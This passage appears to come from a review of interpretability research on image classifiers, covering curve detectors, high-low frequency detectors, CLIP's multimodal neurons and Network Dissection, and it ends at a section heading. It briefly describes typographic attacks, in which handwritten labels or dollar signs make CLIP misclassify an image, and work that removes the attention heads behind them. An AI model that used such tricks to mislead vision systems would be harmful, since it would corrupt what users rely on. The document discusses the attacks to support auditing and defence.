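Another difficulty is the number of weights. Researchers usually start with the largest and stop when continuing becomes impractical, which leaves a long tail of small weights that nobody has read. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much of the computation is in the tail, but they suspect it could be important because polysemantic neurons exist. One way to read more weights at once is to compress many grids into a few recurring patterns. This sometimes works very well, but the patterns can also be polysemantic, and it is hard to build a picture of the whole network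 when every neuron has its own set of patterns.

### Curve detectors

The most thoroughly studied circuit in InceptionV1 ends in ten neurons of mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose these neurons as a test case because researchers disagreed about whether neurons detect meaningful properties. Curves are easy to draw as needed, and the neurons are close enough to the input for a researcher to trace every connection back to the pixels. The training labels have nothing to do with curves, so the network was not directly trained to detect them.

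The layer below, mixed3a, contains simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues found that in the grid of weights connecting an early detector to a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by zeros and small negative numbers. The later neuron activates strongly when there is a piece of curve at each point along a larger curve. The grid from an early detector with the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same path.

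A toy version with invented numbers shows why the negative weights are useful. For a shallow arch, the two grids might be

$$G_{\text{same}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&1&1&1&0\\ 1&0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{\text{opposite}} = -\,G_{\text{same}}$$

If the image contains such an arch, the early arch detectors have an activation of 1 at all five marked positions, and the total is 5. A texture of tiny rings would also activate them at all five positions, but it would activate the early detectors for the opposite orientation just as much, so the total would be 0. A straight line cancels out in the same way, because it is equally close to both orientations. (The real neurons do respond somewhat to straight edges.)

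For a later detector with a different orientation, the whole pattern of weights rotates, and the positive weights come from the early detector that matches the new orientation. If the orientations of the early and late detectors differ slightly, the weights are often larger at the end of the curve where the two align better.

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons really do detect curves, each of which helps to rule out a different mistake:

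1. Feature visualisation produces curves, even with a diversity term, so the curves can't just be something that tends to accompany the real cause.
2. The ImageNet photographs that activate each neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation. This makes it unlikely that the neuron responds to curves in artificial images but mainly does something else in practice.
3. Drawn curves activate the neurons whatever their colour or brightness, in some cases by 24 standard deviations more than the average ImageNet image. Straight lines and sharp corners don't activate them strongly. The neurons therefore don't depend on a texture, or on an object that happens to be round, such as a clock.
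4. As researchers rotate a photograph, one neuron's activation fades and that of the next one in the family rises. The ten neurons are versions of one detector, and not ten detectors that look alike.
5. The weights from the layer below form a sensible algorithm for detecting curves, and the large ones give no sign of a second cause. Tests with images can only cover the images that somebody tries.
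6. Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. If "curve" were the wrong label, these connections would probably make no sense.
7. Researchers set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and obtained neurons that behave much like the originals. An account that sounded right but left out an essential step would have failed here.

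This is far more evidence than anyone usually collects about a neuron, but the evidence from photographs is messier than the list suggests. Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand for neuron 379, without seeing the activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves pointing more than 45 degrees the wrong way. The labels matched the activations well where the neuron responded strongly, but strong responses are very rare. The neuron activates positively in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images he would have labelled as curves apparently activate it weakly or not at all. *Curve Detectors* attributes this at least partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves in photographs.

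A barely active neuron has little influence on the next layer, so counting every activation equally may be the wrong approach. Cammarata and colleagues therefore also weighted each activation by its size. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the neuron's total output.

The other 45 per cent comes from images in which a careful person saw no suitable curve. *Curve Detectors* suggests that many of them contain subtle curves that Cammarata missed, partly because hours of looking at curves had given him afterimages. As evidence, the researchers made pictures of what had activated the neuron in each image, and these often show faint curves. They made each picture by multiplying the activation of each neuron in mixed3a by its weight to neuron 379 and visualising the result. But the largest of those weights come from early curve detectors, so the picture will tend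 to show a curve whenever those detectors are active, whether or not the image contains one. The explanation is plausible, but this evidence for it is not independent of the network.

The neurons are also fragile. Barely perceptible changes in the orientation or radius of a drawn curve can change a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, and Cammarata and colleagues suspect that changing pixels more freely would reveal worse weaknesses.

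Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments don't fully exclude a rare second kind of image that activates the neurons. This hardly matters for understanding how the network normally detects curves, but it matters a great deal to an auditor, because an unknown fault could take this form. Reading the weights narrows the possibilities only for the parts of the network that someone has examined.

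### Writing the weights by hand

The hand-written circuit is the most impressive of the seven arguments. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes it as a "clean room" reimplementation, the software term for rebuilding a program from a description of what it does, without copying its code. A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. Edge detectors feed line detectors, line detectors feed small-curve detectors, and the line and small-curve detectors together feed the final curve detectors.

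*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the artificial neurons with the natural ones on drawn curves and found that they behave approximately alike across a range of radii and orientations. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but its symmetry means that most of the weights are rotated copies of others, which reduces the amount a person has to understand about fiftyfold.

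This establishes that the algorithm the researchers described is enough to detect curves, but it's weaker evidence that the original network does nothing else. The artificial neurons don't handle different colours and textures as well as the natural ones, so the missing weights evidently do something useful. If any of InceptionV1's weights served an unrelated purpose, the hand-written version would lack them, and a comparison using drawn curves would be unlikely to reveal the difference.

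### Dog heads facing left and right

Many researchers already expected to find features like curve detectors. The dog-head circuit is a better test of whether weights are readable deeper in the network, where neurons respond to objects.

ImageNet includes over a hundred breeds of dog, so InceptionV1 devotes many neurons to them. Some of these neurons respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues traced this computation through four layers. The network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and at each step the neurons in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. The two pathways then feed neurons that respond to either orientation. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

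Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. If each inhibited the other at full strength, the final neuron would compute

$$u = \max(0,\, l - r) + \max(0,\, r - l)$$

$u$ is 1 when one of $l$ and $r$ is 1 and the other is 0, but it is 0 when both are 1. This is called an exclusive or. The real circuit behaves only partly like this, and it also has more direct connections from detectors for eyes, snouts and fur to the final neurons. The formula is the same as the boundary detector's, so a researcher who multiplied through these layers without the ReLUs would find nothing.

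In the grids, a neuron for a right-facing head with a neck has positive weights for the head only on the correct side. In the final step, the positive regions for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts end up in the same place.

Training could easily have produced a cruder neuron that added up eyes, fur and snouts anywhere in its window. Such a neuron would also respond to dogs facing either way, and would probably do well on ImageNet, but it would respond to a scrambled dog too. Researchers can tell the two designs apart from the weights even if they never thought to test scrambled pictures, which is an advantage of inspecting weights over testing.

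If the right-facing pathway does what Olah and colleagues think it does, removing part of it should make the network worse at classifying animals that face right. Olah reports that deleting the detector for right-facing heads with necks has this effect. This is a good test because the prediction is so specific. Deleting almost any useful neuron would make the network worse at something, but there is no obvious reason for an arbitrary deletion to affect how it classifies animals facing one way.

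### Families, branches and bands

Tracing circuits one at a time is slow, so the circuits project also sorted all 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families. The first layer mostly detects edges and colour contrasts. The second responds to edges regardless of which side is darker, and the third detects lines, corners and tiny curves. By the fourth layer, mixed3a, there are detectors for triangles and small circles. The fifth, mixed3b, has detectors for boundaries, fur and eyes, and crude ones for small heads.

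A few of these neurons are simple enough to understand at a glance from their weights. One in mixed3a detects black and white images. Almost all its large weights are negative weights from colour detectors, so in effect it computes "not (this colour or that colour or …)".

The catalogue is uneven. The researchers spent months on the curve detectors but only minutes on some other neurons, and they considered some families real and others merely convenient. In 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80 per cent coverage in early vision. (The total depends on which intermediate layers are counted, and *Learned Features* gives a lower figure.) If these estimates are right, the team understood less than a quarter of the neurons in the later layers, where the network represents objects.

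While tracing weights, the researchers kept finding the same abstract patterns in different places. They called them motifs, a term from systems biology. The dog heads' union over cases is one, and the rotation of the curve detectors is another, known as equivariance. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found families of neurons that detect the same thing at different angles, sizes and hues. In the middle layers, mirrored pairs become more common than rotated copies. The weights have the same symmetry as the neurons. If $T$ is a transformation such as a quarter turn, and $a$ and $b$ are connected neurons, then approximately

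$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

For rotations, the grid also turns. A researcher who understands how one early curve detector connects to one later detector can therefore work out most of the other connections between the two families.

To test their understanding, the researchers trained a new network on ImageNet in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and made the other half invariant to rotation. They had not tuned the network and its accuracy was very poor, but in mixed3b it learned counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for fur that parts in a particular direction. As they point out, qualitative researchers can fool themselves, and predicting which features a different architecture will learn is a reasonable check against this. The check would have been stronger if they had published the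 prediction before training the network.

Equivariance helps an auditor because understanding one neuron in a family helps explain the others. But Olah and colleagues warn that a family may not be exactly symmetrical, and that one member may have slightly different connections or an exception. A researcher who reads one neuron and assumes the rest are copies would miss these differences.

Other patterns involve whole layers. An inception module has four branches, and neurons with related functions tend to be in the same one. According to *Distill: Branch Specialization*, Dynamically Typed's summary of the project's article on the subject, all 30 curve-related features of mixed3b are in the 5-by-5 branch. That branch has only 96 of the layer's 480 channels, so this could hardly happen by chance. The researchers suggested that a feedback loop during training causes the grouping. Window size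 may also contribute, since a large curve needs a large window, but it can't fully explain the pattern. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes a small experiment in which a network without branches seemed to have the same grouping. He adds that the pattern breaks down in later layers, probably because of superposition.

The researchers found weight banding by looking at the weights of many neurons side by side. In networks that average each channel over all positions just before the output, the weights of the last few convolutional layers form horizontal stripes. Averaging discards all information about position, so the stripes may help the network use the difference between up and down before it is lost. The researchers did not need a prior hypothesis about the last layers to notice the stripes. Voss and colleagues made them visible by compressing each neuron's input channels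 to three and displaying these as red, green and blue.

### How much of a network this covers

Claims about a circuit can be precise enough to disprove, unlike most claims about a whole neural network. Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if they edit its weights, and that for a small enough circuit this becomes a matter of mathematical reasoning. Writing the curve detectors by hand and deleting the dog-head neuron both tested the researchers' accounts in this way, and either test could have shown them to be wrong.

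The drawback of this precision is that each claim covers very little of the network. In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah put the largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood at about 50,000 parameters, less than one per cent of InceptionV1's weights. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and spent months. They argue that a researcher can usually grasp the basics of a family of neurons within seconds from its feature visualisations and dataset examples, and that their own first impression of the curve detectors was correct. That is encouraging for someone who wants a rough map of the network, but it doesn't help much with a fault that is invisible at first glance.

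The choice of examples also makes it risky to generalise. The researchers picked curve detectors partly because they were easy to study, and in the article on equivariance they say they selected particular neurons to keep the circuits simple. Nobody has shown that a randomly chosen neuron from a late layer could be analysed in the same way, and there are reasons to doubt it. The essay that introduced the dog-head circuit also describes a car detector whose output the next layer spreads over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Those neurons are therefore polysemantic, and their weights are hard to untangle.

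Olah hoped in 2023 that larger structure would make the problem manageable. If features come in families, researchers could understand one family at a time, much as people can understand a huge database because its entries follow a pattern. But he acknowledged that nearly all his examples of larger structure came from the early work on vision, because superposition had made it much harder to find in language models. He also considered having AI systems do the analysis, though auditors would then need a reason to trust those systems.

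By 2024, research that reverse-engineers neural networks had somewhat neglected vision, even though much of its early work was on an image classifier. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) listed among the field's priorities methods that scale to complex models and expansion into "domains such as vision".

Even the initial study of curve detectors was incomplete. The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the range of orientations, which *Curve Detectors* explains partly by the presence of other neurons that respond to curves at two orientations and help fill the gaps. Four years later, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used sparse autoencoders, which search for features spread over several neurons, and found curve detectors that the neuron-by-neuron study had missed.

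## Discoveries that nobody had predicted

Researchers had some reason to expect curve detectors in InceptionV1, because neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals. But neuroscientists had discovered their own most famous feature detectors by accident. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They projected small light and dark spots, because cells in the retina respond well to spots, but one cortical cell barely responded. Then, as they slid a glass slide into the projector, the loudspeaker that played the cell's electrical signals began to crackle. The edge of the glass had cast a faint moving line of shadow, and the cell was responding to this line rather than to the dot on the slide, and only at one orientation.

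Showing the cell more spots would not have revealed this. Hubel and Wiesel then presented lines at many orientations to this cell and others, and found that different cells responded most strongly to different orientations. They came across the stimulus by luck, but the loudspeaker also mattered because it played every response, including responses to things that nobody had meant to show. Several discoveries in artificial vision networks were made in a similar way, when somebody noticed an oddity in a display and then designed an experiment to check it.

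### High-low frequency detectors

While cataloguing the early layers of InceptionV1, the circuits team found fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and to smooth or blurred areas on the other. The team named them high-low frequency detectors. These are the neurons whose contributions cancel out in the boundary detector's expanded weights. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) write that they would not have expected to find such neurons.

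Each feature visualisation has a fine pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other, and the contrast persists with a diversity term. A test for a named texture would have missed this, because the neurons don't need any particular texture. A test for object boundaries would probably have given neuron 136 a good score, and the researcher might well have stopped there. Many of the photographs that activate the neuron most show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But it also responds to the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, where no object ends, so "object boundary" would have been the wrong answer.

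To check their interpretation, Schubert and colleagues created artificial images with fine waves on one side and broad waves on the other. They varied the orientation of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered the full 360 degrees.

The weights gave more detailed evidence. The neurons might have combined smaller detectors that already had an orientation, as the curve detectors do. Instead, their strongest inputs from the layer below, conv2d2, fall into two groups with no preferred orientation, and the groups are the same for every detector in the family. One group responds to fine textures in general and the other to coarse ones. Schubert and colleagues separated the groups with a matrix factorisation, which approximates the weight from input channel $i$ to detector $k$ as

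$$w_k(i,x,y) \approx u_i\, S_k(x,y) + v_i\, T_k(x,y)$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ measure how strongly channel $i$ belongs to the fine group and the coarse group, and neither can be negative. The grids $S_k$ and $T_k$ show where each group raises or lowers the detector's activation. The two grids came out as near mirror images, with $T_k \approx -S_k$, so the detector computes roughly

$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{x,y} S_k(x,y)\,\big[F(x,y) - C(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

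where $F$ and $C$ are the total activations of the fine and coarse groups at each position. If $S_k$ is positive on the left and negative on the right, fine detail on the left and blur on the right both raise the activation. An evenly fine texture adds on one side about as much as it subtracts on the other.

One input neuron, conv2d2 181, already detects contrasts between textures and has its own spatial structure, yet it contributes as if it simply detected fine detail. The groups may be so distinct partly because InceptionV1 has a bottleneck between these two layers, but Schubert and colleagues found similar groups in networks without one.

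These detectors are useful because a camera usually focuses on its subject and blurs what is behind it. A change in sharpness can therefore mark the edge of an object even where its colour and brightness match the background. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Some neurons have negative weights from the detectors where an object should be continuous, so a change in sharpness there counts as evidence that the object is absent.

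### A partial match in the mouse

In 2020, Olah and colleagues wondered whether researchers could use artificial networks to predict features that biologists would later find in animals. They wrote that a successful prediction would be extremely strong evidence that different systems learn the same features, and reported that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

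The result closest to a confirmation comes from Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), who in effect applied feature visualisation to living brains in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. On the first day, they showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to an awake mouse and recorded thousands of neurons in its primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process input from the eyes. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any picture. They then used the network to optimise images, and the next day they showed these to the mouse while recording from the same neurons.

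For each neuron, researchers made one image that the model predicted would excite it most, and 20 others that differed from one another as much as possible while each kept at least 85 per cent of the predicted maximum response. In many neurons, the 20 images revealed a receptive field with two parts. One part contained the same pattern every time, while the other contained a different crop of the same texture. Striped patterns, a standard stimulus for this area, could hardly have revealed this. Natural photographs would not have been much better, because only 0.006 per cent of 41 million crops reached the 85 per cent threshold in the model.

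Recordings from real neurons broadly confirmed the prediction. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the single best image. Ding and colleagues also used a simple recipe to build images with one fixed part and one part filled with shifting texture. These were 86 per cent as effective as the varied images, but images with shifting texture across the whole receptive field were only 31 per cent as effective.

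The mouse neurons resemble InceptionV1's in the frequencies they prefer. In about 77 per cent of the mouse neurons, the part with the shifting texture preferred finer detail than the fixed part. When the researchers replaced the objects and backgrounds of bird photographs with stripes, 99 per cent of the neurons preferred images that contained a boundary, and 39 per cent preferred a boundary marked only by a difference in frequency.

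That is suggestive, but the match is loose in several ways:

- The fixed part of a mouse neuron's receptive field needs a specific pattern, whereas a high-low frequency detector responds to coarse texture in general. Putting random patches of photographs there cut the mouse neurons' response to 55 per cent.
- The other part prefers a particular texture. Textures optimised for other neurons reduced the response to 74 per cent.
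- Frequency by itself predicts little. Its median correlation with the response was 0.09 in the variable part and −0.14 in the fixed part.
- The figures on boundaries and the two correlations come from the model, since the researchers did not run these tests on live mice.

The published comparison is also only verbal and includes no side-by-side measurements of mouse and network neurons. An earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), made a stronger claim, suggesting in its abstract that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. The journal version drops this from the abstract and suggests only that the two kinds of system may share the feature.

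The study by Ding and colleagues was also not a clean test of a prediction. They were looking for any variation that a neuron tolerates, so they did not need to have high-low frequency detectors in mind, which is to their credit. But the idea was already known, and one of them, Sophia Sanborn, had discussed links with neuroscience with Olah's team by 2020. It is fair to conclude that many mouse neurons divide their receptive field in two and tend to respond to finer detail in one part than in the other, as the neurons in InceptionV1 do. We don't yet know whether the mouse neurons and the InceptionV1 neurons compute the same thing.

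### Neurons in CLIP that respond to words

The next discovery led more directly to a fault. OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021. The model learned from images paired with text and had no fixed list of labels. To classify a photograph, a user writes candidate labels and the model picks the best match.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh with spotting an odd neuron in a display of dataset examples. It responded to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man, and to images of the word "spider". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* compares this neuron to the "Halle Berry" neuron that Quiroga and colleagues found in the human brain in 2005, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actress and to her written name.

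A probe trained on photographs with and without spiders would have identified this neuron but not shown that it also responds to the word "spider". Researchers would have had to include pictures of the word, and they had little reason to do that before anyone knew that CLIP could recognise written words.

The researchers also found neurons that seem to count, neurons for styles of art, and one for digitally altered images. Neuron 1330 responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". When the researchers put dollar signs on a picture of a dog, the model classified it as a piggy bank. Other attacks needed only a pen and paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes an apple that the model classified as an iPod because of a handwritten label. OpenAI called these typographic attacks.

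The neurons explain these errors well. If the same neuron responds to a thing and to its name, the two are hard to distinguish in later layers. But the neuron displays don't deserve all the credit for finding the fault. According to the contribution notes, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read. He proposed the attacks once the team knew that CLIP was using text to classify images, and Chelsea Voss then confirmed that they worked.

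Some of the other discoveries were more troubling. A "Middle East" neuron was associated with terrorism, and neuron 1257 responded both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas. A careful developer would have anticipated the second problem and tested for it, because other companies' photo-tagging systems had already caused scandals with the same confusion. OpenAI argued more generally that many biases are hard to anticipate, and that inspecting neurons might help practitioners find some of them early.

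### Switching off the ability to read

Once researchers knew about the weakness, they could look for its source directly. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied versions of CLIP built as vision transformers, whereas the neurons reported in 2021 were in a convolutional network. Each layer of these transformers contains small units called attention heads, which control how much information from each patch of the image goes into a summary vector.

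Hufe and colleagues wrote a wrong label on each of a set of photographs. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the summary vector, one to predict the true object and the other the written label. Accuracy for the object improved gradually through the network. Accuracy for the written label was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and ended above 99 per cent.

To find the heads responsible, they pasted text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured the share of each head's attention that fell on it. If $A_t(x)$ is a head's attention to patch $t$ of image $x$, its score is

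$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

A head that always attends to the bottom of the picture would also get a high score, so the program then tested how heads affected accuracy. It went down the ranking, switched off each head's contribution to the summary vector, and kept it off only if accuracy on the mislabelled photographs improved. It stopped when switching off the next head would have lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by one percentage point or more.

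The resulting set contained at most 10.1 per cent of the heads. Switching them off raised accuracy on a mislabelled version of a 100-class ImageNet set by up to 22 percentage points, and lowered it by less than one point on the ordinary version. In a separate experiment, the researchers left the heads on but varied how strongly they attended to the image. The less they attended to it, the less the written label affected the classification. This is good evidence that the heads cause the weakness. Hufe and colleagues call the set a "circuit", although the word means less here than it did for the curve detectors, because they identified which components carry the text but did not work out how those components recognise letters.

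The treated models are suitable only for tasks that don't require reading text in images. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) proposes an alternative method that needs no labelled images, and criticises the search in *Dyslexify* for becoming noisier in deeper models. All of this work is hypothesis-driven, and it became possible because earlier researchers had noticed and named an odd phenomenon.

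### Stray patches in vision transformers

Anyone who plotted an attention map could see the oddity in the third case. These maps show how much weight a transformer gives each image patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues looked at maps from DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images. Its predecessor's maps had followed the outlines of objects, but DINOv2's had bright specks scattered over plain areas, such as sky.

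The researchers found that the activation vectors at these patches were about ten times as long as the others and made up around 2 per cent of the total. Using linear probes, they found it harder to recover a patch's position or original pixels from one of these vectors than from a normal one, but easier to recover the class of the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

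DINOv2 did better than its predecessor on most standard tests, so there was little sign in its accuracy that some patches were strange. Probing the contents of all patches together would have averaged the strange 2 per cent with the rest. The probes were informative only after somebody had seen the specks and tested those patches separately.

To confirm the explanation, the researchers retrained the network with a few extra vectors, called registers, that did not correspond to any part of the image, and the specks disappeared. Two years later, in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the long vectors to a small set of neurons. By changing where those neurons were active, they could move the specks around the image, or into a blank extra vector added to a trained model, without retraining it. This was a stricter test than removing the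 specks because it required controlling where they appeared.

### The horse and the copyright tag

The best example of a plain fault comes from an older type of image classifier that was not a deep network. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined this classifier, which recognised horses about as well as a neural network did. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in the early twentieth century who appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioners' body language.

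Researchers made attribution, or saliency, maps of photographs of horses and had an algorithm group similar maps together. In one group, the important pixels were on a photographer's copyright tag in a corner of the picture, not on the horse. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag.

The test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags, so the fault improved the classifier's score. Tests for horses, riders or fences would all have missed the fault. The researchers confirmed it with edits as simple as pasting the baseball onto the whale. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

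Members of the same group had already noticed the tag in 2016 while looking at individual maps, so the discovery was only partly due to clustering. Clustering lets an auditor with limited time find such a pattern without studying thousands of maps one by one. But it is better at finding faults that occupy the same place in many pictures, and it might not group the maps for a tag that moved around the image.

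### Do different networks learn the same features?

Discoveries like these are more valuable if they apply beyond the network where researchers found them. The strongest claim about how widely they apply is universality, which holds that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues call their own evidence for universality anecdotal and describe what better evidence would require. Researchers would have to characterise several features carefully, show that the same features form in many models, and then find the same weights connecting them.

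They added that correlation isn't enough to identify a feature. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same photographs, but they will respond differently to a fur coat.

The study of high-low frequency detectors partly met this standard. Schubert and colleagues found individual neurons of this type in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, all between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers. In three networks other than InceptionV1, they also found the two groups of inputs, one for fine and one for coarse textures, with nearly opposite weights, which is evidence about circuits as well as features.

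The sample is still small and includes only convolutional networks trained on photographs. In a version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet, Schubert and colleagues report only "candidate" detectors for three directions. Photographs of places also contain blurred backgrounds, so the detectors may recur as much because of how cameras work as because of how neural networks learn. They acknowledge that an artificial dataset might produce no such neurons. A closer match in the mouse would be especially interesting because mice don't learn to see from photographs.

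Later work has tested the claim on more varied models. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid and colleagues compared image classifiers, image generators and models trained without labels. They found neurons in all of them that respond to the same parts of the same images, but they matched these neurons by correlation, so the objection about fur and dogs applies. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that a transformer originally trained only on text contains neurons that respond to the content of images. Changing these neurons' activations could remove a concept from the model's caption, so they do more than correlate with the concept.

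These studies looked for matches and provide less evidence about how many neurons have none. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2024) compared language models that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that just 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. This makes the strong version of universality look doubtful for neurons, at least outside early vision. It does not refute universality, because a feature spread over several neurons in one model could still match a single neuron in another.

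Universality would help an auditor most with the features that least need explaining, such as edge and boundary detectors, which a network trained on almost any photographs will probably need. The copyright tag depended on one collection of horse pictures, so there is no reason to expect a network trained on another collection to rely on it. Typographic attacks are an intermediate case. They work on several versions of CLIP, presumably because all of them learned from images paired with text. A list of one model's known faults is therefore a good starting point for auditing related models, but it won't reveal faults that come from a new model's own data.

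### The misses that nobody can count

Researchers write up the patterns that turned out to mean something, but they rarely list the displays where they saw nothing or where a pattern disappeared when they tested it. The cases above therefore can't show how often open-ended inspection succeeds, which would require knowing how many surprises there were to find.

OpenAI's account of CLIP includes a rare report of a failed search. The researchers noticed that the model could often tell when one of their own photographs was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even in which neighbourhood. They looked for a "San Francisco" neuron but couldn't find one, and the ability didn't seem to break down into simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the activations contained the information in a more complicated form. They knew they had missed something only because the model's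 behaviour had already revealed the ability. They could not have recorded missing an ability or fault that had not yet appeared in its behaviour.

Ecologists have a partial solution to a similar problem. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams could inspect the same network separately in the same way. If they found $n_1$ and $n_2$ faults, with $m$ in common, the estimated total would be

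$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one team finds 10 faults, the other finds 8, and 4 are in common, the estimated total is 20. The teams would have found 14 between them, leaving about 6 undiscovered. But the formula assumes every fault is equally easy to find. A fault that is hard for one team to see is probably hard for the other too, particularly if they use the same tools, so the real number of missed faults would tend to be higher.

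Hindsight can also make a discovery seem less surprising than it was. Olah and colleagues wrote that high-low frequency detectors had confused them at first but were "simple and elegant" in retrospect. By the end of their article, Schubert and colleagues wondered whether the neurons were so unnatural after all, since photographers have long valued the look of a blurred background. Psychologists might have been less surprised from the start. Ding and colleagues cite research from the 1980s showing that people use spatial frequency to separate objects from backgrounds, and often see the region with finer detail as the object.

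A feature that surprised one team might have been on another team's list of things to test, which weakens the claim that only open-ended inspection could have found it. Before anyone inspects a network, researchers from several fields could, with little effort, write down the features and faults they expect. They could use the list to choose some of their tests, and later to check which discoveries none of them had predicted.

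## Tests that begin with a hypothesis, and what they miss

Many researchers start from a list of expected features. They name a property, test the network for it and get a score. Others can repeat the test and compare two networks by their scores, which is hard to do with a gallery of pictures. Three such methods are commonly used on image classifiers, and they differ mainly in who writes the list.

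### Matching neurons to a fixed list

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues set out to label neurons without anyone having to look at them. They merged several collections of images in which people had already marked and named the contents, mostly pixel by pixel. The merged collection, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes. For each neuron, the program works as follows:

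1. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the neuron's activation at every position.
2. It finds the level that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions. It then enlarges each map of activations to the size of the image and marks the pixels above that level as the neuron's active region.
3. For each concept, it compares the active region with the pixels that people labelled.

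The score is the area that the two regions share, divided by the area that they cover together. If $M_k(x)$ is the active region of neuron $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, then

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union". Suppose the active region has 100 pixels, the labelled region has 80, and they share 30. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 30 = 150 pixels, so the IoU score is 30/150 = 0.20.

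A neuron counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, and it takes the label of the concept that scored highest. This threshold is less lenient than it sounds, because the second step makes high scores hard to reach. The active region covers only about 0.5 per cent of all pixels, so a concept that covers 5 per cent of them can't score much above 0.005/0.05 = 0.1, even if every active pixel lies inside it.

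To check the labels, the researchers showed people the image patches that most activated each neuron of a scene classifier. The raters accepted 71 per cent of the program's labels for the last convolutional layer, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. For the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the program's labels, compared with 82 per cent of the human ones. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden has too few simple colours and textures to describe most early neurons.

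Network Dissection also acknowledges that a neuron will score badly if it detects something that Broden doesn't include. High-low frequency detectors, for example, respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, and none of Broden's 47 textures describes that pattern. The program can return only a concept from the list or no label, however many images it processes. No label is the better outcome, because it leaves the neuron open to further study. If some texture overlapped enough with the active region, the neuron would get a wrong label and a respectable score.

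Broden's vocabulary is also coarse. Each concept corresponds to an English word, and the researchers dropped distinctions such as "left" and "top" when they merged the collections. InceptionV1's mirrored pathways for left- and right-facing dogs' heads would therefore get the same label at best. A longer list would help only with the concepts that somebody thought to add.

### Letting the user supply the concept

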